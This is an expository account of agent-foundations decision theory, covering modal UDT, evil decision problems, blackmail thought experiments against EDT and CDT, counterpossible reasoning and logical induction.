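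The general case has actions numbered from 1 to m and outcomes numbered from 1 to n, with the best outcome first. A modal decision problem is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ in the variables a₁, …, aₘ, where aᵢ stands for "the agent takes action i" and Pⱼ for "outcome j results". A modal decision theory is a list of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ in the variables u₁, …, uₙ, which stand for the outcomes. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true.

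In a decision theory, every uⱼ must also be inside a box. The variables in a decision problem may appear outside boxes. This difference reflects the fact that the world can run the agent, while the agent can only prove things about the world. Putting a theory and a problem together gives the equations

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(U₁, …, Uₙ)

Uⱼ ↔ Pⱼ(A₁, …, Aₘ).

By the fixed-point theorem, every modal decision theory takes a definite action in every modal decision problem.

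Modal UDT is the decision theory that encodes the search from the best outcome down. Order the pairs (j, i) as the search reaches them, by outcome and then by action. For every action except the default, the formula is

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) ],

where the inner conjunction covers every pair (l, k) that comes before (j, i). In words, the agent takes action i if PA proves that i leads to some outcome and proves no conditional that comes earlier in the search. It takes the default action under the same condition, or if PA proves none of the conditionals.

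### Computing what the agent does

In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to the program that had checked the matches between modal agents. The addition took only a few lines of Haskell and let them quickly try variations on the agent.

They tested a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will one-box. The program's output showed modal UDT taking its default action, whatever that is. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had already proved a different result on a whiteboard. When they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake, and the corrected proof matched the program's result.

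The chain of worlds shows what goes wrong. Suppose that one-boxing comes first on the agent's list of actions:

| World | Agent takes | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and up | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

At world 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes the first action on its list. At world 1 it finds that two-boxing "leads to" $1,001,000, because it doesn't two-box at world 0, the only lower world. By world 4, one-boxing has brought $1,000,000 at one lower world and $0 at another, and two-boxing has also brought two different amounts. No conditional linking an action to a payoff holds at every lower world, so the agent falls back on its default.

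The box is empty even if the agent's default action is to one-box, since PA doesn't prove that the agent will one-box. A program that one-boxes without reasoning would get the million.

### Evil decision problems

The LessWrong user drnickbone had argued that every decision theory fails on some problem that seems fair. Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. For any such theory T, let b be the action T takes in the following problem: agents that take b get the second-best outcome, and all other agents get the best one. This definition is circular because b and the problem depend on each other, but the fixed-point theorem makes it consistent. T takes b and gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best one.

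Choosing at random doesn't help T if there are three or more actions. The problem can give the best outcome only for the action T is least likely to take, with ties going to whichever comes first on a list.

One would like to dismiss these problems as unfair, in the way that a problem that rewards agents for having a particular name would be unfair. Fallenstein's condition for fairness is that the outcome depends only on the action. A problem is provably extensional if

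GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b are now whole lists of sentences about the actions of two agents. If the problem mentions the agent's action only outside boxes, this condition holds automatically. It can fail if the problem depends on what PA proves about the agent. For instance, "true" and "PA is consistent" are both true, but PA proves only the first. An agent that takes an action unconditionally and one that takes it because PA is consistent therefore act alike but can get different results from a predictor that searches for proofs.

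The condition excludes the Newcomb problem with a proof-searching predictor but doesn't exclude evil problems. An evil problem compares the agent's action with a fixed description of what T does, so the outcome doesn't depend on what can be proved about the agent. Therefore no modal decision theory gets the best available outcome in every provably extensional problem.

### The optimality theorem

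Fallenstein's positive result lets the agent's proof system depend on the problem:

**For every provably extensional modal decision problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem.**

To search in PA+φ, the agent replaces □X with □(φ → X), as PrudentBot did with the consistency of PA. Because the problem is extensional, each action i has one outcome f(i), the same for every agent that takes it. Let φ be the sentence that lists all these outcomes. Let j\* be the best outcome on the list and i\* an action that leads to it. Then:

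1. PA+φ proves that if the agent takes i\*, it gets j\*. By extensionality, it gets what any agent that takes i\* would get, and φ states that this is j\*.
2. The search therefore stops when it reaches j\* and i\*, if it has not stopped already.
3. Wherever it stops, the agent takes the action in the conditional it has proved. PA+φ is sound, so the agent gets the outcome in that conditional, which is at least as good as j\*.
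4. No agent can do better than j\*, so the agent gets j\*.

The theorem is informative even though adding φ may seem like telling the agent the answer. An agent can know exactly what each bill is worth in the five-and-ten problem and still fail, because a spurious proof stops it from using the information. The theorem shows that this can't happen to modal UDT in an extensional problem when its proof system is strong enough.

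Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the agent doesn't need a special axiom for each problem. Every modal sentence without variables keeps the same truth value far enough up the chain of worlds, so PA+n can prove the whole list of outcomes if n is large enough. Christiano suggested another strengthening, which Fallenstein proved. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory on an extensional problem if it uses a true extension of PA that proves what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets.

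In the two-action evil problem for modal UDT searching in PA, the agent takes action 1 at world 0 in the chain of worlds, action 2 at world 1, and action 1 at every later world. PA+2 therefore proves that the agent takes action 1. A version of modal UDT that searches in PA+2 can prove that action 2 brings the best outcome, so it takes action 2. This stronger agent has its own evil problem, which a still stronger one can solve. For each problem, some version of modal UDT is strong enough to solve it, but no version can solve them all.

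Christiano did not think evil problems count against UDT in the sense he cared about. The rival does better because it can work out something slightly too hard for UDT, and UDT would do equally well if somebody told it the rival's decision.

### Why the theorem doesn't supply logical counterfactuals

The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents put in its place, while a logical counterfactual concerns what would have happened if the same agent had returned something else. In an evil problem, the two comparisons give different results. A different agent would get the best outcome, but if T itself had returned a different action, the description of T inside the problem would presumably have been different too, so T would still have gotten the second-best outcome.

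Fallenstein also tried to read logical counterfactuals off the agent's proofs. A problem is fully informative if, for each action, PA proves exactly one conditional about its outcome. It is then natural to treat the outcome in that conditional as what the action would have led to. By this standard, modal UDT always chooses well in fully informative problems. When PA proves too little, an observer can at least see from the proofs not to expect the agent to do well. For example, if action 1 pays off only when PA is consistent and action 2 only when it isn't, PA-based modal UDT proves nothing useful and takes its default action.

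Fallenstein then found a problem in which the proofs give no warning. Action 2 always brings the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. A program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but modal UDT searching in PA takes action 2:

| World | Agent takes | Does PA "prove" it doesn't take action 1? | Outcome |
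|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | yes | worst |
| 1 | action 2 | no | middle |
| 2 and up | action 2 | no | middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, so PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The problem is fully informative, and the method gives a definite answer about action 1 that seems wrong, since PA doesn't prove that the agent avoids it.

This is a spurious counterfactual. The implicit chicken rule ensures that the agent takes each action in some world, so conditionals about an untaken action aren't all trivially true. But PA can prove falsehoods in these worlds, so a problem that depends on what PA proves may turn out differently there. An agent searching in PA+1 takes action 1 and gets the best outcome, because PA+1 excludes world 0. However, Fallenstein noted that one can construct a similar problem for a stronger proof system.

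Even without such problems, modal UDT evaluates only the agent's own actions. Slepnev had called his idea "logical causality", and Demski objected in a comment that the name suggested it could answer arbitrary mathematical counterfactuals, such as "What if π = 3?".

### When others reason about the agent

The optimality theorem covers worlds that run the agent but not worlds that contain someone trying to prove what it will do. LaVictoire showed that no similar theorem can hold for worlds of the second kind, using an example he worked out with Herreshoff. The example has two worlds and two actions, a and b. In the first world, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes a. The second world is the same, but with b in place of a. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first world, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory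 succeeds in both.

The reason is that a decision theory's action depends on the agent's surroundings only through boxed formulas. At world 0 of the chain, all boxed formulas are true whatever those surroundings are, so the agent takes the same action there in both problems. For PA to prove that the agent takes a, the agent must take a at every world of the chain, including world 0, and the same goes for b. So PA can't prove that the agent takes a in one problem and b in the other.

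This argument doesn't apply if the predictor uses PA+100, which ignores the first hundred worlds. But *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that even a predictor with a much stronger theory than the agent's can't always work out what the agent will do. The agent in the post is escalating modal UDT, which uses a stronger theory for each successive search so that later searches can take account of the failure of earlier ones. Its choice can depend on what the predictor proves, and PA+100 can't rule out that PA+100 is inconsistent and proves everything. The post gives a world in which PA+100 therefore fails to predict the agent. In another world the prediction succeeds, but a program that always takes the same action does better than escalating modal UDT. LaVictoire had conjectured that neither would happen.

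Being able to prove what others will do can also be a disadvantage. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the total is at most 10, each gets the number they named, and otherwise both get nothing. A person playing against a proof-based agent understands how it works and names 9. The agent proves this, then proves that naming 1 yields 1 and that naming anything higher yields nothing, so it names 1. The agent would have done better if it were built to refuse such splits and the person, knowing this, had asked for less.

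### Bargaining between modal agents

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of modal agents to games with any number of players and actions. Each agent must know which position it is playing and needs a separate formula for each action. The definition guarantees that the agents reach a definite outcome, though that outcome may not be good.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* presents an idea from a MIRI workshop, using a four-round prisoner's dilemma. The players know each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements by modal cooperation. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over four rounds, they get 8 each if they always defect and 12 each if they always cooperate. If one player defects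 in a single round and they otherwise cooperate, that player gets 14 and the other gets 9. Both totals are higher than the 8 from mutual defection, so each player has some reason to accept even the agreement that favors the other.

Suppose each player is a modal agent that goes down a list of agreements and picks the first one it can prove the other player will pick. Ann's agent tries 14–9 in her favor, Bob's tries 14–9 in his, and both then try 12–12. If all the searches use PA, the agents fail to agree. At world 0 each agent picks its own favorite, so neither picks 12–12 at every world, and at every higher world both of each agent's searches fail.

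Escalation solves this particular problem. If both agents use PA+1 for their second search, they can ignore world 0. Each then picks 12–12 at world 1, because no lower world is relevant, and at every higher world, because the other agent has picked it at all the relevant worlds below. This agreement depends on both agents having 12–12 on their lists and reaching it at the same stage.

Logic doesn't determine what should be on the list. If Ann's agent will accept 9 whenever Bob's agent insists on 14, Bob does better by insisting. If each agent accepts only what its own side considers fair, a slight disagreement about fairness leaves Ann and Bob with 8 each. A compromise is to accept an unfair offer only some of the time. If Ann's agent accepts Bob's demand with probability one half, and both agents defect throughout when it doesn't, Bob gets 11 on average and Ann gets 8.5. Both do better than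 they would without an agreement, but Bob gets less than the 12 he could have had by agreeing to an equal split, so he gains nothing by exaggerating what he is owed.

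## 2014 to 2015: the paper "Toward Idealized Decision Theory"

Soares and Fallenstein wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* while work on modal UDT was under way. Modal UDT was for readers who already took logical counterfactuals seriously, and the paper was meant to explain to everyone else why they mattered. MIRI released the paper in December 2014 as the second of six reports on its research agenda, and it came out again in July 2015.

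In "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", Soares and Fallenstein call for a procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and some preferences, and identifies the best action available to that agent. They want the procedure as a definition, so that a designer can say what a practical program is supposed to approximate. They don't expect anyone to run it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare this aim with the history of chess-playing machines. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a calculating machine can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer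 can search the whole tree, but his description gives programmers an ideal to approximate.

*Agent Foundations* is the overview of MIRI's agenda, and decision theory is one of its six topics. Three others concern reliable agents: how an agent should model a world that contains it, how to reason under logical uncertainty, and how to reason about successors more intelligent than oneself. The last two are how to design systems that tolerate their makers' errors and how to specify what an agent should value. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI.

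The agenda lists two open problems in decision theory. The first is to find a theory of counterfactuals that always identifies the best action available to an agent. The second is to work out how other algorithms would be affected if a deterministic procedure returned a different output from its actual one. The agenda treats these as safety problems because Pearl-style causal reasoning seems powerful enough to support a very capable system, so someone could build one before either problem is solved. Such a system might face Newcomblike problems, for instance a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its code and predict its actions with 90% accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein argue from idealized agents and don't show that a working system would have the same faults.

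### Evidential blackmail

The case against EDT concerns an artificial agent that plays the stock market and has invested in a company whose chief executive may be involved in a scandal. The agent puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4% and would lose $150 million if there were one. A researcher who is known to be honest and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code finds out whether there is a scandal. She also predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message.

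She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, she explains this procedure and asks for the money, but does not reveal which of the two cases holds.

An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays. But paying can't prevent a scandal that either has or hasn't happened, so a CDT agent refuses. The difference is large when we work out what each kind of agent loses on average:

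| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | message arrives, loses $100 million | no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | no message, loses nothing | message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Both agents suffer from the scandal equally often, but the one that pays also loses $100 million in nearly every case where there is no scandal.

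Ellery Eells had defended EDT against similar examples by appealing to the agent's self-knowledge. In the medical versions of Newcomb's problem, the hidden condition affects the choice through the agent's desires. Once the agent has noticed its craving, giving in to it is no further evidence of illness. Soares and Fallenstein designed their case so that this defense fails. The researcher responds to the choice itself, so however well the agent knows its inclinations, the message still guarantees that either it pays and there is no scandal, or it refuses and there is one.

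A defender of EDT can point out that among agents that have received the message, those that pay lose less. The same comparison, among agents with the same evidence, favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The case therefore shows that an EDT agent's preferences change over time, not that EDT contradicts itself about who ends up richer. Before any message arrives, the agent would prefer to be one that refuses to pay.

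Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, offers a different reply. If the researcher makes her prediction by simulating the agent, an agent reading the message can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. This uncertainty brings its reasoning closer to what UDT recommends. If the simulated agent always gets the message, scandal or not, and cares about the real agent's money, refusing after reading the message no longer implies a scandal. If the agent also weights each situation by the number of copies reading the message in it, paying has an expected loss of about $100.1 million and refusing about $1.2 million, so an EDT agent refuses. But this works only if the researcher simulates the agent. If she instead proves what the agent will do, as FairBot does with its opponents, there is no simulated agent to read the message.

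Philosophers now call the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation meaning "one or the other but not both". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree that it counts against EDT, but prefer a case that doesn't need such an unusual predictor. In their case, captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light twice, with his memory erased in between. The light is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. John knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

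If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he paid earlier, so it is weaker evidence. In a version of the case that avoids disputes about how to reason after memory loss, a red light then means about an 87% chance of torture. EDT therefore tells John to pay, although paying doesn't affect the coin and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. Only John predicts his own behavior, so the objection doesn't depend on the powers of the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's example.

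### Counterfactual blackmail

In the case against CDT, the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both her and the agent at least $150 million. After she deploys it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She is very risk-averse, so she deploys the virus only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. She never deploys it against an agent that would refuse, so that agent loses nothing. Refusing can be better even if her predictions are imperfect. If she mistakenly deployed the virus against a refusing agent with probability e, that agent would lose $150e million on average, which is less than $100 million as long as e is below two-thirds.

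A defender of CDT can answer that an agent already facing the virus should obviously choose the smaller loss. A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* notes that people often do pay blackmailers, as in ransomware attacks, and think they are better off for it. The commenter also argues that losing money to a blackmailer doesn't show that a decision theory is bad, since an attacker could target followers of any theory.

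The researcher in this example doesn't single out CDT, though. She cares only whether the agent would pay, so an agent that refuses is safe whatever theory it follows. The point about the smaller loss is harder to answer, because it is the two-boxer's argument again. It concerns what to do after the virus is in place, while Soares and Fallenstein ask what sort of agent to build. A designer who follows CDT would agree with them on that question and build an agent that refuses.

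### Why the agent won't repair itself

If CDT recommends building a different kind of agent, perhaps designers could start with a CDT agent and let it rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein test this idea on the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with the following schedule:

1. At time 1 the agent may change its own code.
2. At time 2 it is copied.
3. At time 3 each copy may change its own code.
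4. At time 4 the copies play each other.

At time 1 the agent can cause both future players to cooperate by becoming a cooperator. This brings 2 instead of the 1 that defection would bring, so CDT recommends the change. If the agent hasn't changed by time 3, CDT recommends against it. Each copy now treats the other's code as something it can't affect, so neither sees any benefit in becoming a cooperator.

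The agent wants the same things at both times, but it constructs its counterfactuals from a different point and so holds different facts fixed. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals its optimization target. Under CDT this target changes over time, and a CDT agent will give something up to stop it from changing.

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) rewrites itself to act, from then on, in whatever way looks best from the counterfactuals it constructs at the moment of rewriting. People on LessWrong call the resulting theory "Son-of-CDT". A comment under *Can you control the past* points out that this theory still ignores correlations that existed before the change. If the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, it will cooperate with copies made on Wednesday but defect against copies made on Monday.

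Retro blackmail exploits this weakness. The virus and the sums are the same as before, but the researcher now works from a copy of the agent's original source code. After she obtains the copy, but before she decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can patch itself to refuse payment. She knows this, and predicts from the original code whether the agent will apply the patch.

A CDT agent treats her prediction as fixed. Its losses, in millions of dollars, then look like this:

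| | Researcher predicts the patch | Researcher predicts no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent applies the patch | 0 | 150 |
| Agent doesn't apply it | 0 | 100 |

If she predicts the patch, she doesn't deploy the virus, and the agent's choice makes no difference. If she predicts no patch, she deploys it, and a patched agent loses $50 million more than an unpatched one. So the agent leaves itself unpatched. She predicts this correctly and collects $100 million, although an agent that applied the patch would have lost nothing. A CDT agent certain that she predicts no patch would pay $49 million to avoid having the patch forced on it.

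A CDT agent would turn the patch down even before the researcher stole the code, provided she was going to get the original version. The agent's decision can't change what that version would do, so it would consider the patch useless from the moment the agent started running.

For this reason, a defender of CDT has a better answer to retro blackmail than to the copying example. A CDT agent wants to stop following CDT at time 1 in the copying example, but it never wants the patch in retro blackmail. The objection that the patch would have saved it money assumes that the prediction changes along with the choice, and two-boxers deny that choices should be evaluated this way. The case therefore gives them no new reason to think CDT irrational.

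The argument does work, however, as a reply to the suggestion that designers can leave the repair to the agent. The designer chooses the original code, and that choice causes both what the agent does and what the researcher predicts. So even a designer who follows CDT should want an agent that refuses, but a CDT agent will never turn itself into one. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but retro blackmail isn't an example. An EDT agent would apply the patch, because applying it is good news about what the researcher has predicted.

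*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes a related complaint by the philosopher Arif Ahmed about how CDT behaves over time. The simplest argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and CDT appears to violate the second principle.

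Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if nobody finds a satisfactory theory in time. Designers might have an AI work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time to think. But the AI would need some decision theory to use in the meantime, and its designers would have to trust that theory for this task. Even if the designers settled for CDT at this stage, they would have to say which part of the physical world counts as the agent's action.

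### Choosing policies

The first of the paper's two remedies is Dai's proposal that an agent should compare policies before it considers its observations. Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection, though the December 2014 abstract used the term "strategy selection". In counterfactual blackmail, the agent sees that refusing whenever it finds the virus is the better policy, so it would refuse if it ever found the virus.

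The general argument in "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" is that a policy can depend on observations in any way, so an agent that chooses among policies can always choose to do exactly what an agent that updates would do. It picks another policy only if that policy is better. An agent that updates isn't as free to imitate one that chooses policies.

This comparison judges what is better by the agent's prior, before it has observed anything. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects that standard, arguing that a loss that is certain from some earlier viewpoint doesn't matter to an agent that never occupied that viewpoint. Such an agent still has reason to commit itself to future actions, based on its beliefs at the time, but it need not act as if it had committed before learning what it already knows. A designer is in a different position because she chooses before the agent has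 observed anything.

Policy selection alone does not rescue CDT. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that chooses policies would refuse in counterfactual blackmail but still pay in retro blackmail, where the researcher's prediction comes from a copy that the agent's choice of policy doesn't cause. The definitions give the following results for an agent that has no chance to patch itself:

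| | Evidential blackmail | Counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | pays | pays | pays |
| CDT | refuses | pays | pays |
| CDT that chooses policies | refuses | refuses | pays |
| EDT that chooses policies | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| UDT | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The fourth row shows that policy selection and ordinary conditional probability are enough for the blackmail cases. In evidential blackmail, choosing a policy before any message arrives gives no evidence of a scandal, so an EDT agent that chooses policies calculates an expected loss of $0.6 million from refusing and $100.2 million from paying. The reasons to go beyond these methods are the problems with conditional probability described at the start, such as the cosmic rays and the division by zero for an agent that knows its own code.

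### Drawing a graph of algorithms

The second remedy is to evaluate an action by supposing that the agent's algorithm returns it everywhere the algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein first try to express this with a graph like those used in timeless decision theory, where one node represents the agent's algorithm, A(). The agent sets that node to each policy in turn and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

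The method requires someone to supply the graph. CDT has a milder version of the same problem. A detailed description of the world contains transistors but no single object called "the agent's action", and an agent spread over several machines has no obvious boundary. Treating the action as one node also discards information that could matter. If some actions need more computation than others and the agent might overheat, its best action depends on the transistors that the graph leaves out.

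A graph for UDT must also identify an abstract algorithm from the physical processes that carry it out. Suppose the agent's model of the world lists every molecule, including those of two computers running the same algorithm. One computer's code is written in a different programming language or deliberately scrambled. Nothing in the molecular description identifies the two computers as running the same algorithm.

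It is also unclear how to test for sameness. Comparing the text of the code would miss the translated copy, just as CliqueBot fails to recognise a copy of itself with an added comment. Comparing outputs would count any program that returns the same answer, including one that returns "cooperate" whatever the agent does. No program can decide in general whether two others always give the same output. Soares and Fallenstein cite the modal agents as evidence that something like this recognition is possible in restricted settings. However, those agents are given each other's source code and do not have to find it in a physical environment.

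Finding every exact copy would not be enough. Suppose an opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. The graph gives this result only if it has an arrow from A() to the opponent's move and a node for the random element. A graph that connected only exact copies would lack that arrow, and the agent would defect.

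This opponent refers to the agent's algorithm, but other programs may be related to that algorithm without mentioning it. For example, a program might base its move on a rough model of how the agent behaves. To handle such programs, the graph needs a rule for how a change in one mathematical fact affects another, which Yudkowsky's graphs had also lacked. Without this rule, the graph only records dependencies that its author has already decided on.

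The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz later asked why an agent using functional decision theory has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility because some possible agents do choose that action. But like Fallenstein's optimality theorem, this proposal compares the agent with other agents, so in evil decision problems it can give a different answer from a logical counterfactual.

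### What the proof search could not do

The other attempt to formalize logical counterfactuals is proof-based UDT, which searches through outcomes from best to worst. It needs no graph, because a proof about what the environment returns must account for every copy of the agent.

In retro blackmail without the chance to patch, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are to pay and to refuse. The agent starts with the best outcome, 0, and looks for a proof that one of the policies leads to it. It finds no such proof for paying, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then refuses, because it finds a proof that refusing leads to 0: the blackmailer's copy of the agent would also refuse, so she would never deploy the virus.

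Soares and Fallenstein concede that the search, besides needing a halting oracle, can fail in environments where no useful proof exists. In a random environment, an action may lead to one outcome or another, so PA can't prove that it leads to either. If the chances are known, the environment program can return an average, as in the counterfactual mugging, but this doesn't help an agent that is unsure of the chances or of what its own model implies. Proofs may also be unavailable when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about this one.

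An agent can do badly even if it finds every proof it looks for. The paper's example is the number game, which Slepnev described in 2011. The agent foresees that a person will claim 9 out of 10, so it settles for 1. In the paper's version, the person doesn't know how UDT works. She has only heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and she writes 9 because she assumes it will foresee this.

The paper calls it uncomfortable that greater predictive power leaves an agent worse off. A reputation for refusing lopsided splits might have helped, but the agent can't take this into account because PA proves that she writes 9 whatever the agent does, once the agent has simulated her. Choosing a policy doesn't help either, because the agent can compute her number before it observes anything.

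The objection that Soares and Fallenstein regard as more serious uses a program that barely makes a decision at all:

```
def U():
    if A() == High: return 3
    if A() == Med: return 2
    if A() == Low: return 1

def A():
    return Low
```

"Toward Idealized Decision Theory" calls this agent "const Low". Proof-based UDT should identify High as the best action available to it, since U would return 3 for High. But PA proves that A doesn't return Med, and a false premise implies anything, so PA also proves "if A returns Med, U returns 3". The search starts with the outcome 3, and if it tries Med before High, it selects Med as the best action, even though the agent can't take Med and U would return only 2 for it.

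The search avoids this error when the agent being examined is proof-based UDT itself, because that agent would act on any such proof and so make PA unsound. This is enough for an agent that only has to make its own choices, but not for the paper's stated aim of identifying the best action available to any agent in any environment.

Replacing the call to A with High would give the right answer here, but it would fail in an environment that also contained a disguised copy of A. One could also argue that const Low has no options to evaluate. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex an algorithm must be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. If the rock doesn't, a definition of the best action must specify which algorithms count as agents, and they don't offer such a definition.

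### Counterpossibles at the center

In July 2015, a shorter version of the paper appeared at a Berlin conference on artificial general intelligence under the title *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Soares and Fallenstein left out the blackmail cases, the discussion of EDT, and policy selection. They kept the prisoner's dilemma against a copy as the objection to CDT and presented the rest as a search for a way to evaluate counterpossibles, their word here for logical counterfactuals.

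The short paper gives an example from outside decision theory. Much of the internet's security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. That security would fail if P = NP, which roughly means that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. Even if someone proved this, it would still seem correct to say that the internet's security would fail if they were equal. Yet in formal logic, the claim that the internet would be unharmed would be just as true, because a false premise implies both conclusions.

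People appear to make reasonable judgments about what would follow if something impossible were true, but the proof search can't represent those judgments. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic program would break if it returned something other than its actual output, and how that would affect other programs. They aren't sure these questions have answers.

Soares and Fallenstein expected the difficulty to become more pressing for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent would calculate the probability of each outcome conditional on "A returns a", which again means conditioning on something with probability zero if the agent knows it won't take action a. However, an agent can know the laws of logic and its own source code without having worked out what the code returns. They thought a theory of this kind of uncertainty might help with counterpossibles,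 but no satisfactory theory existed in 2015.

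## 2015 to 2018: from proofs to probabilities over logical facts

In their agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein listed decision theory and logical uncertainty as separate problems. The two soon merged, because an agent that relies on proofs can't evaluate an action when it finds no proof about it. Slepnev's agent gives up if PA proves no utility for some action, and modal UDT falls back on its default action. Outside small examples, an agent with limited time can't find proofs about most consequences of its actions, so it has to guess at what it hasn't computed.

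Probability is the usual tool for guessing, but ordinary probability theory doesn't cover guesses about facts you could work out just by thinking for longer. Suppose you know which algorithm a computer runs but not what it will output. If the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you could work it out without any new information, whereas no amount of thought would tell you the result of a coin toss you didn't see.

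Under the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. This causes trouble for mathematical claims. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because an implication with a true conclusion is true. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same rule, it is already certain of every mathematical fact, including what its own code will return. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice still assume this logical omniscience.

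### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) dropped the assumption and treated probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, a reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy and sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%.

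A slow deductive process lists theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before the process reaches them.

Traders are programs that test the prices by placing orders each day, and these orders can depend on all the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of truth values to sentences that is consistent, by Boolean logic, with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit.

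Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars by then. After that, every share it buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth a dollar, so its profits grow without limit.

**The logical induction criterion: no efficient trader exploits the market.**

A sequence of prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one for any deductive process. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single trader and searches for prices at which that trader would gain nothing by trading.

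Such prices exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 80 cents". Everyone should buy if the price is below 80 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, since it is then false. If a trader could jump from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, no price would be stable, but a continuous trader passes through a point at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, over a sequence of such sentences, the price converges to 80 cents and gets so close that no efficient trader can work out which side it will fall on.

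Several consequences of the criterion would be useful to an agent choosing actions. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run as its input n grows, and PA might be unable to prove that every output is one of these three. The inductor still learns to price "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" close to 1 by day n, even if the program would need vastly longer than n days to finish. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and waiting for them to pay out.

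The inductor also learns to make its prices for the three outputs add up to about $1, even when it can't predict which will occur. If nobody can efficiently predict certain late digits of π, it learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. It learns to estimate its own current prices accurately as well.

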